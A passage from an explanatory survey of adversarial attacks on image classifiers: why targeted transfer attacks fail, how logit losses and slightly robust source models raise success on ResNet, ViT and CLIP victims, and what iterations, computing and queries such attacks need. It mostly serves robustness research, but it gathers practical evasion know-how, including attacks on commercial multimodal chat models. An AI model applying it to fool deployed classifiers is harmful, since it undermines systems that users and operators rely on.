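Real attacks also succeed much less often when they aim at a chosen label. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, BSR from a ResNet-50 fooled the plain ViT on 54.3% of images when any wrong label counted. The targeted version reached 4.4%, even with 300 iterations instead of 10. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, fell from 90.6% to 13.0%.

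*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this drop to differences in which areas of an image models respond to. For the correct class, different models mostly respond to the same area, where the object is. The image contains no object of the target class, so the attack has to create evidence for that class, and models differ in where they respond to it. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 put the evidence for "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, but a ResNet-50 responded to the lower right of the image, and the attack failed.

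The Everywhere attack puts evidence for the target class all over the image. It cuts the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random in each iteration and places each on an otherwise blank image. It then pushes these nine images and the full image towards the target class together. With VGG-16 as the source, the area that most influenced the source covered 38% of the area that most influenced a ResNet-50. The attack raised this overlap to 65% and the success rate with an ordinary loss from 0.3% to 16.4%.

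Some of the early pessimism about targeted transfer arose because researchers stopped their attacks too soon. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that simple attacks transfer surprisingly well if they run for enough iterations. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one whose gradient does not shrink as the attack progresses.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient shrinks

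Let $z_i$ be the source model's logit for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability after the softmax, and $t$ the target class. A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises

$$J_{CE}=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad\text{for } i\neq t.$$

As the source grows confident in the target class, $p_t$ approaches 1 and every other $p_i$ approaches 0, so all these derivatives approach zero. The gradient for the pixels shrinks with them, as *S$^4$ST* (2024) shows with the chain rule. Its formula can be rearranged as

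$$\frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial x}=\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,(w_i-w_t)^{\top}\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features entering the last layer, and $w_i$ holds that layer's weights for class $i$. Every term contains the probability of a class other than the target, so the sum goes to zero even if the features remain sensitive to the pixels.

The logit loss drops the softmax and raises the target's logit directly:

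$$J_{logit}=-z_t,\qquad \frac{\partial J_{logit}}{\partial z_t}=-1.$$

This derivative is the same however confident the source becomes. Suppose a source has only two classes, "dog" (correct) and "teapot" (the target), and let the margin be the teapot logit minus the dog logit. The table gives the size of the derivative for the teapot logit under each loss:

| Margin | Probability of "teapot" | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
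|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 1 |

Between a margin of −5 and a margin of 10, the cross-entropy derivative falls by a factor of about 22,000.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and MI-FGSM only the sign of a running total of gradients, so a small gradient does not by itself make the step smaller. Small gradients can still weaken an attack that uses momentum. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm adds each raw gradient to the running total, so the large early gradients outweigh the tiny later ones and the direction hardly changes. The original MI-FGSM mostly avoids this by scaling every gradient to the same size before adding it.

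*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the logit margin rose quickly for a few iterations and then stopped growing, but with the logit loss it kept growing and the attack transferred to VGG-16 much more often.

A larger margin on the source can make up for losses in transfer. Suppose the source's margin starts at −10, the victim's starts at −6, and the victim's rises by a fifth as much as the source's. If cross-entropy stalls when the source's margin reaches 10, the victim's margin rises by 4, to −2, and the label is still "dog". If the logit loss raises the source's margin to 25, the victim's rises by 7, to +1, and the label becomes "teapot".

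Weng and colleagues' own remedy is to keep cross-entropy but divide the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A margin that used to stall at 10 now stalls at $10T$. In the two-class example, a $T$ of 5 makes the derivative at a margin of 10 about 500 times larger. With $T$ at 20, the logits behaved much as they did under the logit loss.

### The same targeted attack on ResNet, ViT and CLIP

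Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), tested all three kinds of classifier with the same set of adversarial examples. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and randomly assigned each class as the target for one image. Their result therefore depends less on an easy target than results from tests that used only "hen".

Springer and colleagues ran the attack with a standard ResNet-50 as the source and with slightly robust ones, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. In each of 300 iterations, the attack randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image, smoothed the gradient and added it to a momentum term.

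They measured the training budget of the robust sources by the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), so an ε of 1 here does not mean 1/255. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, it is a change of about 0.66/255 per value. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of that. Targeted success rates in per cent were:

| Victim | Logit loss: standard source | Logit loss: ε = 0.1 | Logit loss: ε = 1 | Cross-entropy: standard source | Cross-entropy: ε = 0.1 | Cross-entropy: ε = 1 |
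|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| NASNet-Large | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 10.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 46.7 |
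| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 encoder | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

With the standard source and the logit loss, the attack produced the target class on 153 images against the ResNet, 39 against the Vision Transformer and 4 against CLIP. These differences are too large to be sampling error. With the cross-entropy loss, the attack succeeded on one image against CLIP, no more than random wrong labels would give.

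ResNet, ViT and CLIP rank in the same order in all six columns, but the gaps between them depend on the source model. The targeted success rate on the ResNet was 38 times the rate on CLIP with the standard source, but only about twice the rate on CLIP with the source trained at ε = 1. Someone who tested only the standard source would wrongly conclude that targeted attacks from ResNets do not work on CLIP.

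The ResNet victim is ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of the 50-layer design, and it is not typical of convolutional networks. Attacks using the standard source and the logit loss succeeded least often against it and most often against DenseNet-121, out of eight victims. ResNet-50 V2 was therefore not especially easy to fool, even though the source is also a ResNet.

CLIP and ViT-B/32 have nearly the same architecture, so the difference in their resistance must come mostly from training. The ResNet and the Vision Transformer differ in architecture and may also differ in training, so the difference in their resistance has no single clear cause.

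The best ε for the source model depends on the victim's architecture. With the logit loss, success rates were highest at an ε of 0.1 for all eight convolutional networks and at an ε of 1 for both transformers in the table. They fell again at higher values. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture would have to compromise between the two values.

The choice of loss matters less once the source is slightly robust. With the standard source, the logit loss was better on every target, often by a factor of three or more. With the ε = 1 source, cross-entropy was better on seven of the eight convolutional networks, while the logit loss was better on ViT and CLIP.

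That result also shows that shrinking gradients are only part of the explanation, because Springer and colleagues' momentum term rescaled every gradient. The direction of the gradient may matter too. Cross-entropy uses part of the perturbation to lower the logits of the target's closest rivals on the source model, and the target may have different rivals on the victim model.

### Do the internal features transfer too?

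A victim model can predict the target class even if most of its internal features have hardly changed. Springer and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the representation, their term for the features in the layer just before the output.

They picked ten images as targets and 990 others as starting points. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they altered the starting image, within 16/255, until its representation in the source was as close as possible to that of the target image. They then passed both images through the victim and measured the cosine similarity between the two representations there. If the source and the victim use similar features, a match in the source should carry over. The average similarities were:

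| Victim | Standard source | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For every victim, similarity rose with a slightly robust source and fell again with a strongly robust one. Similarity peaked at roughly the same ε as targeted success, and this ε was lower for convolutional networks than for transformers.

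Springer and colleagues explain both results by shared features. In their account, a standard network relies partly on fragile features that few other networks use. Light adversarial training removes the most fragile features, and the remaining ones overlap with those of every network the researchers tested. Heavy adversarial training also removes features that standard networks use, so attacks made on a heavily trained network no longer affect standard networks.

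The matching peaks support this account but do not prove it, because something else about slightly robust sources, such as their cleaner gradients, could raise both measures. The evidence for CLIP is also weaker than Springer and colleagues suggest in calling its feature transfer high, because CLIP's similarity was already 0.529 with the standard source, from which almost no targeted attack succeeded. CLIP may give fairly similar vectors to any two photographs, and the comparison has no figure for unaltered pairs to check this. The rise of 0.084 is therefore more informative than the level of similarity. In the same test on CIFAR-10, CLIP's similarity stayed between 0.755 and 0.773 whatever the source.

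### Newer attacks and other transformers

Attackers no longer need a slightly robust source to reach a Vision Transformer. Wang and colleagues' benchmark ran targeted attacks from a standard ResNet-50 at 16/255, with 300 iterations for the iterative ones. Selected success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
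| Logit | 22.8 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.7 |
| OPS | 19.7 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 24.8 | 34.3 |
| CFM | 54.2 | 62.9 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 63.7 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 72.7 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 72.6 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 88.6 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| TTP (generator) | 71.8 | 52.4 | 32.8 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 30.5 | 47.8 |
| M3D (generator) | 89.2 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 76.4 |

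CFM, from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), mixes features of unaltered images into those of the attacked image, so the evidence for the target class has to be strong enough to outweigh the mixed-in features. L2T searches for the combination of image transformations that helps the attack most in each iteration.

The plain ViT has the lowest rate in every row for targeted attacks from ResNets, but the other transformers are less resistant. Visformer was easier to fool than VGG-16 with five of the seven attacks, and L2T produced the target class more often on Swin than on VGG-16 or Inception-v3.

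Attacking more convolutional networks at once did not help a basic attack transfer to transformers. Wang and colleagues combined ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as sources, and the basic ensemble attack produced the target class at least 98.9% of the time on three of those four networks. It never did so on ViT, and it succeeded on at most 0.9% of images for each of the other three transformers. A stronger ensemble method, MBA, succeeded on 14.8% of images for ViT and 68.5% for Visformer.

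Wang and colleagues conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally work better than those designed for untargeted ones, but their results don't support this well. L2T, an untargeted method, beat the Everywhere attack on all seven victim models in the table, and two of the four targeted methods did worse on average than every untargeted one.

The benchmark's version of the logit attack was probably not working at full strength, so its row also needs care. The attack produced the target class for only 57.2% of images on the ResNet-50 used to compute it, while several other attacks reached 99% or more on the same model. From a ResNet-50 to VGG-16 at the same budget, Zeng and colleagues got 61.9% with the logit loss and Springer and colleagues got 40.0%, compared with 22.8% in this benchmark.

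### Trained generators

The TTP and M3D attacks train a generator on many images before using it to produce perturbations. The generator therefore has to learn patterns that suggest the target class on most of those images, whereas a per-image attack can exploit details peculiar to one image.

Early generators each targeted one class, so covering ImageNet would require training 1,000 of them. Fang, Kong and colleagues built CGNC, described in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, to target many classes with one generator. CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a {class}" into a vector, and CGNC combines a compressed version of that vector with the input image's features. Further layers use the full vector to generate the perturbation, and a final function keeps the change to each pixel within the budget.

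CLIP only describes the target class in this attack. During training, the gradients come from an ImageNet classifier, which remains the source model. With ResNet-152 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and eight target classes, success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 12.7 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| C-GSP (generator without CLIP) | 64.2 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 37.7 |
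| CGNC | 85.7 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| CGNC tuned for one class at a time | 91.1 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 68.9 |

It is unclear how much of CGNC's gain comes from CLIP's text. When Fang and colleagues removed the layers that use the full text vector, the attack's success rate on VGG-16 fell from 63.4% to 56.6%. Then replacing the remaining text input with plain class codes made almost no difference on VGG-16 and lowered the rate by about 3 points on GoogLeNet. They did not test the removed layers with plain codes, so the layers could account for much of the improvement whether or not they use text.

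The gap between generators and per-image attacks is probably smaller than these studies suggest. *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) reports 80.1% success for its generator from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and 9.8% for the logit attack. Zeng and colleagues got 70.0% with the logit loss for the same models and budget, and Springer and colleagues got 77.9%. Both versions also resized the image at random and smoothed the gradient, so the 9.8% may reflect how the logit attack was run.

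Generators also do worse when they cover more classes. With DenseNet-121 as the source and four target classes, LFAA reached 72.9% on ResNet-50. With 100 target classes split evenly between two generators, it reached 39.8%. CGNC's rate likewise declined as Fang and colleagues raised the number of classes from 8 to 200. Springer and colleagues' figures cover all 1,000 classes, so they can't be fairly compared with a generator's rate on a handful of targets.

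Fang and colleagues tested attacks only on convolutional classifiers, as did Wang, Shi and Wang. In the benchmark, M3D had a success rate of 89.2% against VGG-16 and 32.5% against the plain ViT, so training a generator on a ResNet does not remove the gap between the two classifiers.

### What a low success rate means

A transfer rate depends on both the source model and the victim. A victim with a strong defence of its own should have a low rate whatever the source, but the rates of undefended models do not stay low across sources. Zeng and colleagues' attacks with the logit loss made VGG-16 predict the target class 61.9% of the time when the source was ResNet-50, 36.3% when it was DenseNet-121 and 2.2% when it was Inception-v3. VGG-16 would look almost immune if Inception-v3 were the only source tested.

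Changing the source can also reverse the ranking of architectures. Xu and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 and CLIP as sources also included CGNC and an attack based on Weng and colleagues' loss. With "hen" as the target class and a budget of 32/255, twice that of the tests above, average success rates in per cent were:

| Victim family | CGNC from ResNet-50 | CGNC from CLIP | Logit Margin from ResNet-50 | Logit Margin from CLIP |
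|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.9 | 22.1 | 58.2 | 7.6 |
| DenseNet | 88.4 | 45.3 | 79.3 | 8.0 |
| ViT | 27.5 | 60.7 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Swin | 49.1 | 10.7 | 23.4 | 11.2 |

CGNC fooled ResNets about three times as often as Vision Transformers when the source model was a ResNet, and about a third as often when the source was CLIP. Unlike the Vision Transformers, Swin was fooled less often when the source changed from a ResNet to CLIP. The plain ViT is closer in design to CLIP's image encoder than Swin is, so similarity between the source and the attacked model fits these results better than a general difference between convolution and attention. Similarity in training may matter as well as design, because the two sources differ in both.

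As with UnivIntruder, Swin's low rate is partly due to the strict definition of success, since CGNC from CLIP put "hen" among Swin's top five labels for 50.9% of images.

CLIP's 0.4% has the same limitation. With full access, Wang, Jia and colleagues could fool CLIP classifiers with much smaller changes than they needed for standard classifiers of the same architecture. CLIP was protected in Springer and colleagues' test because it differed from a standard ResNet-50, but an attacker who suspects that the victim is a CLIP model can download a more similar source model. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has no CLIP victim, so it is unknown how often L2T or M3D would reach a target class on CLIP from a ResNet-50.

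The evidence for resistance is stronger for adversarially trained models, since they also keep some of their accuracy under white-box attack. Every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the benchmark's one adversarially trained model, including L2T, which reached 93.6% on Visformer. OPS reached 45.2%, more than twice its rate on the undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and no other attack in their targeted tests shows one nearly as large.

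The source model also affects how well attacks transfer to adversarially trained networks. Springer and colleagues attacked networks adversarially trained at ε = 3 and found that adversarial examples from the standard ResNet-50 did not transfer. The success rate rose substantially as they made the source model more robust.

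## How many iterations and how much computing does an attack need on each model?

An attacker with full access to an undefended ResNet, Vision Transformer or CLIP classifier needs about ten or twenty iterations to fool it on nearly every image. Untargeted transfer attacks level off after roughly 10 to 50 iterations, while targeted ones keep improving for hundreds. The computing per iteration varies much more. One gradient through CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder takes about 21 times as many operations as one through a ResNet-50, and some attacks compute 20 gradients per iteration.

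The total is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{cost}=T\times G\times c$$

Here $T$ is the number of iterations, $G$ the number of gradients in each iteration, and $c$ the number of operations for one gradient. A white-box attack does all of this computing on the victim model, while a transfer attack does it on the source model. An attack computed on a ResNet-50 therefore takes the same amount of computing whether the victim is another ResNet or a large CLIP model. A query attack sends altered images to the victim and uses its outputs, so the effort it takes depends mainly on the number of calls.

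### Iterations with full access

Researchers normally fix the number of iterations and report the model's accuracy after the attack. Nobody seems to have directly counted the iterations PGD needs on a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and CLIP under the same budget, but results at fixed settings narrow the possible range.

In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, FGSM, which computes only one gradient, fooled ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on more than three quarters of images, and PGD fooled them on the rest. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ten iterations of the plain iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images.

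*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) ran ten iterations of PGD on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Average accuracy across 12 datasets fell from 66.52% to 3.40% at a budget of 1/255, and to 0.07% at 4/255. More iterations at the larger budget could therefore lower average accuracy by at most another 0.07 percentage points.

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) used 100 PGD iterations on CLIP's Vision Transformer encoders but only 10 on its ResNet encoder, both at 4/255. In the same paper, ten iterations reduced the accuracy of CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder to 0.15%, averaged over five datasets. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder kept 0.1% on ten other datasets. The Vision Transformers therefore don't need ten times as many iterations, since the extra ones could have lowered accuracy by at most a fraction of a percentage point.

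### Iterations for transfer attacks

Wang and colleagues followed common practice and used 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Their untargeted step size was 1.6/255, so ten steps in the same direction add up to the full perturbation budget of 16/255.

Ten may be slightly too few. *LGV* (2022) found that the plain iterative attack from a single source model reached its highest transfer rate at around 50 iterations, on every victim tested. Still, untargeted attacks converge quickly compared with targeted ones. Zhao and colleagues measured targeted success after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, with a ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. The rates in per cent were:

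| Victim | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

Between 100 and 300 iterations, the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose another 9.2 points with the logit loss, whose gradient does not shrink as the source grows confident, and 3.2 points with cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues repeated the logit test on DenseNet-121 five times and got averages of 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%, so the shape of the curve does not depend on a single run.

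Stopping early can also make comparisons between attacks misleading. On DenseNet-121, the two losses were 2.4 points apart after 20 iterations and 29.9 points apart after 300. Another of Zhao and colleagues' tests attacked several source models at once. In that test, the Po+Trip loss, which makes the gradient grow during the attack, beat cross-entropy by 5.2 points after 20 iterations but was 3.3 points worse after 100.

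More iterations don't make a weak attack strong, though. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 with the logit loss. With random resizing alone, the success rate was 0.2% after 10 iterations, 1.2% after 100, 1.7% after 200 and 1.5% after 400. The paper's own method, RAP, computes the gradient after adding the small perturbation that most weakens the attack. With RAP added, the rates were 0.0%, 3.8%, 6.6% and 7.9%. The attack with RAP was still improving slowly at 400 iterations, whereas the one without it had stopped improving by about 200.

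All of these targeted curves are for convolutional victims, so it is unclear whether a Vision Transformer or CLIP victim would need more iterations. The nearest evidence is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which tested targeted transfer to six commercial chat models that accept images. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. These chat models are not classifiers, but a limit of around 300 iterations seems reasonable for them too.

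Zhao and colleagues argue that limiting an attack to a few iterations is unrealistic, because a real attacker can let the program run longer. An attack that fails after 20 iterations is therefore poor evidence that the victim model is safe.

### Gradients per iteration

One attack can need twenty times as much computing as another, even if both run for ten iterations. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration. VMI-FGSM also computes gradients at random points near the current image, typically 20, and uses their average to correct the update. The averaging formula given earlier for *The Power of Decaying Steps* needs $N_eN_p+1$ gradients, so five random perturbations with four transformations each would require 21.

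The computing needed per iteration also varies among targeted attacks. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that needs two forward passes per iteration, one for the whole image and one for a part of it. According to the paper, three competing methods (SI, Admix and EMI) need five or more.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark runs most attacks for the same number of iterations, but some attacks need more computing per iteration. Using images crafted on a ResNet-50, VMI-FGSM fooled the plain ViT on 31.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 14.5%, but VMI-FGSM computed about 20 times as many gradients. Running MI-FGSM for 200 iterations would take the same amount of computing, but it probably wouldn't match VMI-FGSM's success rate, because untargeted attacks level off early. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

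Some improvements need almost no extra computing. DIM, for example, still computes only one gradient per iteration. It fooled the same ViT on 27.5% of images, achieving most of VMI-FGSM's improvement over MI-FGSM with about a twentieth of the computing.

A defence can also increase the computing an attack needs. Kim and Um's defence for CLIP makes two versions of each image and takes four gradient steps on each before classifying them. An attack that accounts for the defence must repeat this process in every iteration, so each iteration takes roughly 12 times as much computing. This attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary PGD with 100 iterations.

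### Operations per gradient

The usual unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition. He and colleagues give 3.8 billion multiply-adds for a ResNet-50 to label one image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a Vision Transformer, the count follows almost entirely from the number of layers $L$, the number of tokens $n$ and the length $d$ of each token:

$$L\,(12nd^2+2n^2d)$$

The first term covers the learned linear maps, which process each token separately. The second covers the steps in self-attention that compare and mix every token with every other.

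ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and 197 tokens of length 768, which gives 17.4 billion multiply-adds. Turning the patches into tokens brings the total to 17.6 billion. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder has 24 layers and 257 tokens of length 1,024, for a total of 81 billion.

An attack then needs a backward pass to get the gradient. Training needs gradients for the pixels' path through the network and for the weights, and so takes about three times the computing of a forward pass. An attack can skip the gradients for the weights, so a forward and a backward pass together cost about twice the forward pass. In trillions of multiply-adds per image, the totals are:

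| Attack | Gradients | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 0.0076 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| 10 iterations | 10 | 0.076 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| 10 iterations, 20 gradients each | 200 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 32 |
| 300 iterations | 300 | 2.3 | 11 | 49 |
| 300 iterations, 20 gradients each | 6,000 | 46 | 211 | 972 |

The amount of computing varies by a factor of up to 6,000 with the choice of attack and by a factor of 21 with the choice of model. Most of the difference between models comes from their size and patch size. ViT-B/32 has the same layers as ViT-B/16 but only 50 tokens, so a forward pass takes about 4.4 billion multiply-adds, not much more than for a ResNet-50.

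Computing a gradient through CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder takes about as much computation as computing one through an ordinary ViT-B/16. The text vectors for the class names don't depend on the image, so the attacker computes them once and reuses them in every iteration.

In a transfer attack, the victim model affects the total computing needed only through the success rate. At the rates Springer and colleagues found for their 300-iteration targeted attack from a standard ResNet-50, an attacker who can use any photograph that works would need about 7 attempts per success on another ResNet-50, 26 on a Vision Transformer and 250 on CLIP. Each attempt takes 2.3 trillion multiply-adds, so the totals are roughly 15, 58 and 570 trillion. With the source trained at ε = 1, CLIP takes about four attempts, or 9 trillion multiply-adds, so a better source reduces the total far more than using less computing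 per attempt would.

### Running times and costs paid in advance

Zhao and colleagues report about three seconds per image for 300 iterations, processing 20 images at a time on an Nvidia P100, a graphics processor from 2016. Their images were 299 by 299 pixels, which raises the computation on a ResNet-50 to about 4.1 trillion multiply-adds. The P100 can in theory do about 4.7 trillion per second, so at full speed the attack would take just under a second. Programs rarely get close to the theoretical speed, so three seconds is plausible.

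At that pace, 1,000 images take 50 minutes. The most computationally demanding attack in the table above, on CLIP's ViT-L/14, would take about 12 minutes per image on the same processor if it ran at the same speed. Computing is therefore not much of a barrier to someone attacking a few photographs.

Running time grows nearly in proportion to the number of iterations. On a Vision Transformer, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) measured 0.52 seconds for one PGD iteration, 2.09 for five and 4.04 for ten. (PGD did not lower the model's accuracy in that experiment, which suggests a problem with the set-up, so only the times are useful here.)

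Some attacks also need a lot of computing before they alter the first image. *LGV* trains the source model for ten more passes over the training data and saves 40 sets of weights. The paper describes this as a small addition because it takes less than 7.7% of the computing used for the original training. For a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, that is still about 146,000 trillion multiply-adds, the same as 64,000 of the 300-iteration attacks in the table. LGV makes sense for an attacker who has many images to alter or can download weights that somebody else has prepared.

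A universal perturbation also requires most of its computing up front. UnivIntruder runs 5,000 steps with 64 images per step, which requires 320,000 gradients. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, that takes around 4,200 trillion multiply-adds, including a forward pass on each unaltered image. This is about as much computing as 1,900 of the 300-iteration attacks on a ResNet-50, but the attacker can then add the pattern to any number of photographs without further optimization.

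### How a query attack finds its way

In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the victim's top label for each image sent. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* builds on an earlier method, Sign-OPT. The attacker picks a direction in which to change the image, then uses binary search to find how far the image must move before the label changes. The search repeatedly halves the range that contains this distance.

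The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. They tilt the current direction slightly, move the image by the old distance along the new direction and ask for the label. The boundary is further away in the new direction if the label is still correct, and nearer if it is wrong. Each test takes one query, and the attacker adds up the results of $q$ random tilts to estimate the best way to turn.

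The estimate is poor because an image has so many dimensions. For an image of $d$ numbers, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}.$$

With 150,528 numbers and 200 queries, this is about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Reaching 0.1 would take about 2,400 queries for a single turn.

A source model can supply a better guess. The paper's method, Prior-OPT, computes a gradient on one or more source models, measures on the victim how much each gradient changes the distance to the boundary, and weights it accordingly, so a poor source has little influence. A source gradient with a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's is as useful as those 2,400 random tests.

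### Query counts for ResNet, ViT and CLIP

The paper tested this on CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder, using sources trained only on ImageNet. An attack counted as a success if the overall size of the perturbation was below a limit equivalent to about 8/255 for every pixel value, although individual values could change by more. Untargeted success rates in per cent, with the same limit for all victims, were:

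| Victim | Source models | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 87.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| ViT | ConViT | 26.2 | 65.7 | 94.7 | 99.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 13.4 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 19.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 47.3 | 51.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ConViT | 29.2 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Five models | 39.2 | 63.0 | 85.9 | 89.8 |

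(ConViT is a transformer with a built-in preference for nearby patches. The five models are ResNet-50, ConViT, two other transformers and a plain ViT.)

Without a source model, attacks using 10,000 queries succeeded on 98.3% of images for the ViT and 95.9% for ResNet-101, but only 19.4% for CLIP. After those queries, the average perturbation was more than seven times as large on CLIP as on either of the others. CLIP therefore needs the most queries of the three, even though it is the easiest to fool with full access.

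The images account for some of this gap. The CLIP test used 1,000 photographs that CLIP and all five source models labelled correctly, and these are probably easier than average and further from the decision boundary. CLIP's encoder is also large. But the result also fits the pattern for transferred perturbations. CLIP's boundary may be very close to an image in only a few directions, which random search seldom finds.

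The source models helped attacks on CLIP more than the differences in training would suggest. A single ResNet-50 source raised the success rate after 10,000 queries from 19.4% to 51.4%. Against the ViT, where there was hardly any room for improvement, the same source slightly lowered the rate, from 98.3% to 97.3%. With five sources, the attack on CLIP succeeded more often after 1,000 queries than the attack without sources did after 10,000.

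An attacker can save more queries by starting from a transferred adversarial example instead of a random direction. Starting the attack on ResNet-101 from a PGD example computed on ResNet-50 raised its success rate after 1,000 queries from 42.0% to 94.6%. For the ViT, starting from an example computed on ConViT raised the rate from 26.2% to 83.6%. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* does not report this variant for CLIP.

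The source model can't completely replace the random tests. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, a version that used only ResNet-50's gradients reached a 2.3% success rate after 2,000 queries and never improved. Sign-OPT, which uses no source model, reached 30.2% after 10,000 queries and 61.2% after 20,000. Its untargeted attack on the same model reached 85.9% after 10,000, so targeting a specific label more than doubles the number of queries needed here.

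Query attacks are slow as well. On an Nvidia V100, 10,000 queries to ResNet-101 took 112 seconds per image with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT using one source model. The same attacks on Swin took 88 and 203 seconds. These times are for a victim model running on the attacker's own machine. Against an online service, the number of queries matters more than the time, because the operator can charge for queries, limit them or notice thousands of nearly identical pictures.

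## Which differences in architecture explain the gaps?

No single component explains why attacks transfer well between some architectures and poorly between others. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Ranked from the strongest evidence to the weakest, they are:

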